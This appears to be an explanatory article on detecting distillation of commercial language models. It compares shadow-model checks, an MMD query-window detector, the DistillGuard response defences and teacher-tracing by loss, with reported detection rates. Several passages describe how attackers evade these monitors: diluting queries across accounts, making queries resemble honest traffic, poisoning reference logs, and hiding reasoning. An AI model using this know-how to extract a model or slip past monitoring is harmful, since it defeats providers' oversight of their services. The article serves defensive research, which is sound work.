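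Data from Rawat and colleagues allow the same calculation for a benchmark. A student with 3 billion parameters solved 39.8% of 500 mathematics problems before training, 53.4% after learning from GPT-OSS 120B, and 45.6% after learning from Qwen3 8B on the same prompts. If GPT-OSS were the private target, the student could have gained 5.8 of its 13.6 points from Qwen3 8B instead. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the remaining 7.8 points are a rough estimate.

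An owner can use both figures. The total gain estimates how much the client could have learned, and the gain over the control estimates how much of that required the target.

### What movement would and wouldn't reveal

Rawat and colleagues found that 32 responses were enough to identify the right teacher for a student with 1.5 billion parameters. This is useful for investigating a finished model, but it doesn't help a monitor much, because the monitor already knows the responses came from the target. If a few dozen responses leave a detectable trace, almost every regular customer's shadow model will show one.

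Even honest heavy users would probably score high, as with image classifiers, so the monitor would need honest clients' scores to judge the size of the gain.

The shadow could also miss some kinds of distillation. Anthropic describes DeepSeek using Claude as a grader for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different answers and is trained to favor those that score well. A shadow trained to imitate Claude's grades would learn to grade answers, while the attacker's student would learn to solve the problems. Some attackers may also collect tasks from the target to train their own models and have little use for its answers.

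Large AI companies can train far bigger students than a monitor could afford to train for each client, which makes the shadow's lower bound even weaker.

### A detector that reads only the queries

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, took a much cheaper approach in June. Their detector trains no student and ignores the target's responses. A ready-made language model, the *encoder*, turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then compares a window of 1,500 recent queries with past honest traffic, using a statistic called *maximum mean discrepancy*:

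MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *x*′ are different queries from the window, *y* and *y*′ are different queries from the honest sample, and *k* measures how similar two queries are. If both groups cover the same topics in the same proportions, the three terms roughly cancel. If the window has a different mix, its queries resemble each other more than they resemble the honest ones, and the result is positive.

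Liu, Guo and Dong set the threshold by comparing pairs of honest samples and taking the value that 95% of the results fell below. This requires no examples of attacks. They then tested 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, some with both kinds mixed in the same window.

| Attack queries in the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

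The detector flagged 0.3% of honest windows, although a 95% threshold would be expected to flag about 5%. The rate was probably lower because the detector averages each window's score over 20 honest samples, which makes it steadier than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. Even at 0.3%, a service with ten million queries a day would fill about 6,700 windows and get about 20 false alarms a day, which could take a lot of work to review.

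The honest windows were also easy to recognise. Liu, Guo and Dong split each set of normal queries, using 80% as the reference and the rest as honest test queries, so both came from the same source. Many sets covered a single task, such as judging film reviews. Customers of a general chatbot are far more varied, and a new customer with an unusual task might look like an attacker.

Detecting a diluted attack requires a large window of queries. In a test on five of the pairings, the detector caught 74.4% of windows with 5% attack queries when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when it held 100. The average account in the campaigns against Claude sent about 670 queries, too few to fill the larger window. The owner could combine queries from several accounts, but an attack would be detectable only if it made up a large enough share of the combined traffic.

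The detector also needs clean past traffic. When 5% of the reference queries came from attackers, it flagged 62.7% of honest windows and almost none of the windows with 5% attack queries. If distillation has been going on since late 2024, as the agencies state, a provider can't assume that last year's logs are clean.

In one experiment, Liu, Guo and Dong also trained the attacker's students and so measured how evading detection affects a student's fidelity, which is rarely done. The target classified film reviews as positive or negative. Choosing queries that looked more like honest ones cut detection at the 5% share from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the student's fidelity from 78.3% to 70.1%. A shadow model would probably have shown this loss, but a detector that uses only the queries could not.

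### Students that test defences

Jiang's *DistillGuard*, from March, comes closest to describing how to train a shadow model on text, although it doesn't detect extraction. It measures how well a student learns when the service alters its responses. The teacher was Qwen3 14B and the student was Qwen2.5 7B. The 10,000 prompts covered mathematics, programming and general instructions. The table gives four of the nine defences Jiang tried, with scores as percentages of problems solved.

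| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher's own responses, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Responses cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that seriously weakened the student, but it also made the service nearly useless for mathematics. The other results suggest that the agencies' advice to alter responses subtly may not work well. However, Jiang tested only one teacher and one student, both from the same family, with an attacker who didn't filter the data. According to Help Net Security, the agencies also suggest sending suspects to a weaker model, which *DistillGuard* doesn't test.

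Jiang divides each student's score by the score of a student trained on unaltered responses, so both scores include what the student could do before training. In programming, the student may have started close to 90% and learned little from the teacher even without a defence. The ratio would then be close to 1 whether or not the defence worked. Subtracting the untrained student's score would distinguish the two cases.

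A shadow model can also underestimate what a client has gained. In the row without reasoning, the student ended up worse at mathematics than before training, so a monitor using the same simple method would conclude that the client had gained nothing. But Jiang points out that a better attacker could have the student write its own reasoning, using the target's final answers as a guide, and recover part of the loss.

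### Tracing the teacher of a finished model

In July, Rawat and colleagues published a method that examines the suspect's finished model instead of the traffic. They collect each candidate teacher's responses to public prompts and subtract the finished model's loss on those responses from an earlier version's loss. The teacher whose responses show the largest drop in loss is the most likely source. Among ten candidates, the method correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all seven public models known to have learned from it.

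Deciding whether any distillation took place was harder. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold on the gap between the top two candidates. A threshold chosen on their own students was right in 85.5% of cases with those students but only 53.6% of cases with public models. The size of the gap depended mainly on the teacher. In a separate test, they detected all 12 students of the two teachers that write out long reasoning, but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't. A monitor for a single target could set its threshold for that target, but would have to reset it for every new version. It may have little time to do so, since MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to Anthropic.

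Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers to test students that had learned from its full reasoning, the method failed to identify the right teacher for any of them. This might be less of a problem for a shadow, since the monitor could train and test it on the same kind of text that the client received.

Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1 itself. OpenAI's o1 ranked near the top of the candidate teachers, which fits the American accusations, but so did QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese model. The researchers call these results preliminary and warn that the candidates may have learned from each other.

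### During the campaign or after release

The methods differ in what they need and how early they can help an owner. No one has tested the shadow check in the second row.

| Method | What it needs | When it can help |
|---|---|---|
| Window detector of Liu, Guo and Dong | Queries and clean past traffic | During querying, once a window is full |
| Shadow check for text | Queries, responses, an open model, a control and honest clients' scores | During querying, after a training run |
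| *DistillGuard* | A student and a set of test prompts | Before or during an attack, to choose a defence |
| Detection by Rawat and colleagues | Token probabilities from the suspect model and an earlier version, and candidate teachers' text | After the suspect model is available |

Early detection is possible. Anthropic used metadata and technical infrastructure to find MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. An owner could use the same signals, which take little compute to check, to link accounts before training one shadow model on their combined log.

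The log could be useful again after the company releases a new model. Rawat and colleagues assume that the investigator doesn't know which prompts the distiller used, but an owner has the exact responses it sent to the suspect accounts. The owner could check whether those responses are more predictable under the new model, relative to its earlier version, than similar responses that the owner never sent to anyone. A clear difference would be evidence, which a shadow model can't provide, that the company had trained on those accounts' data.
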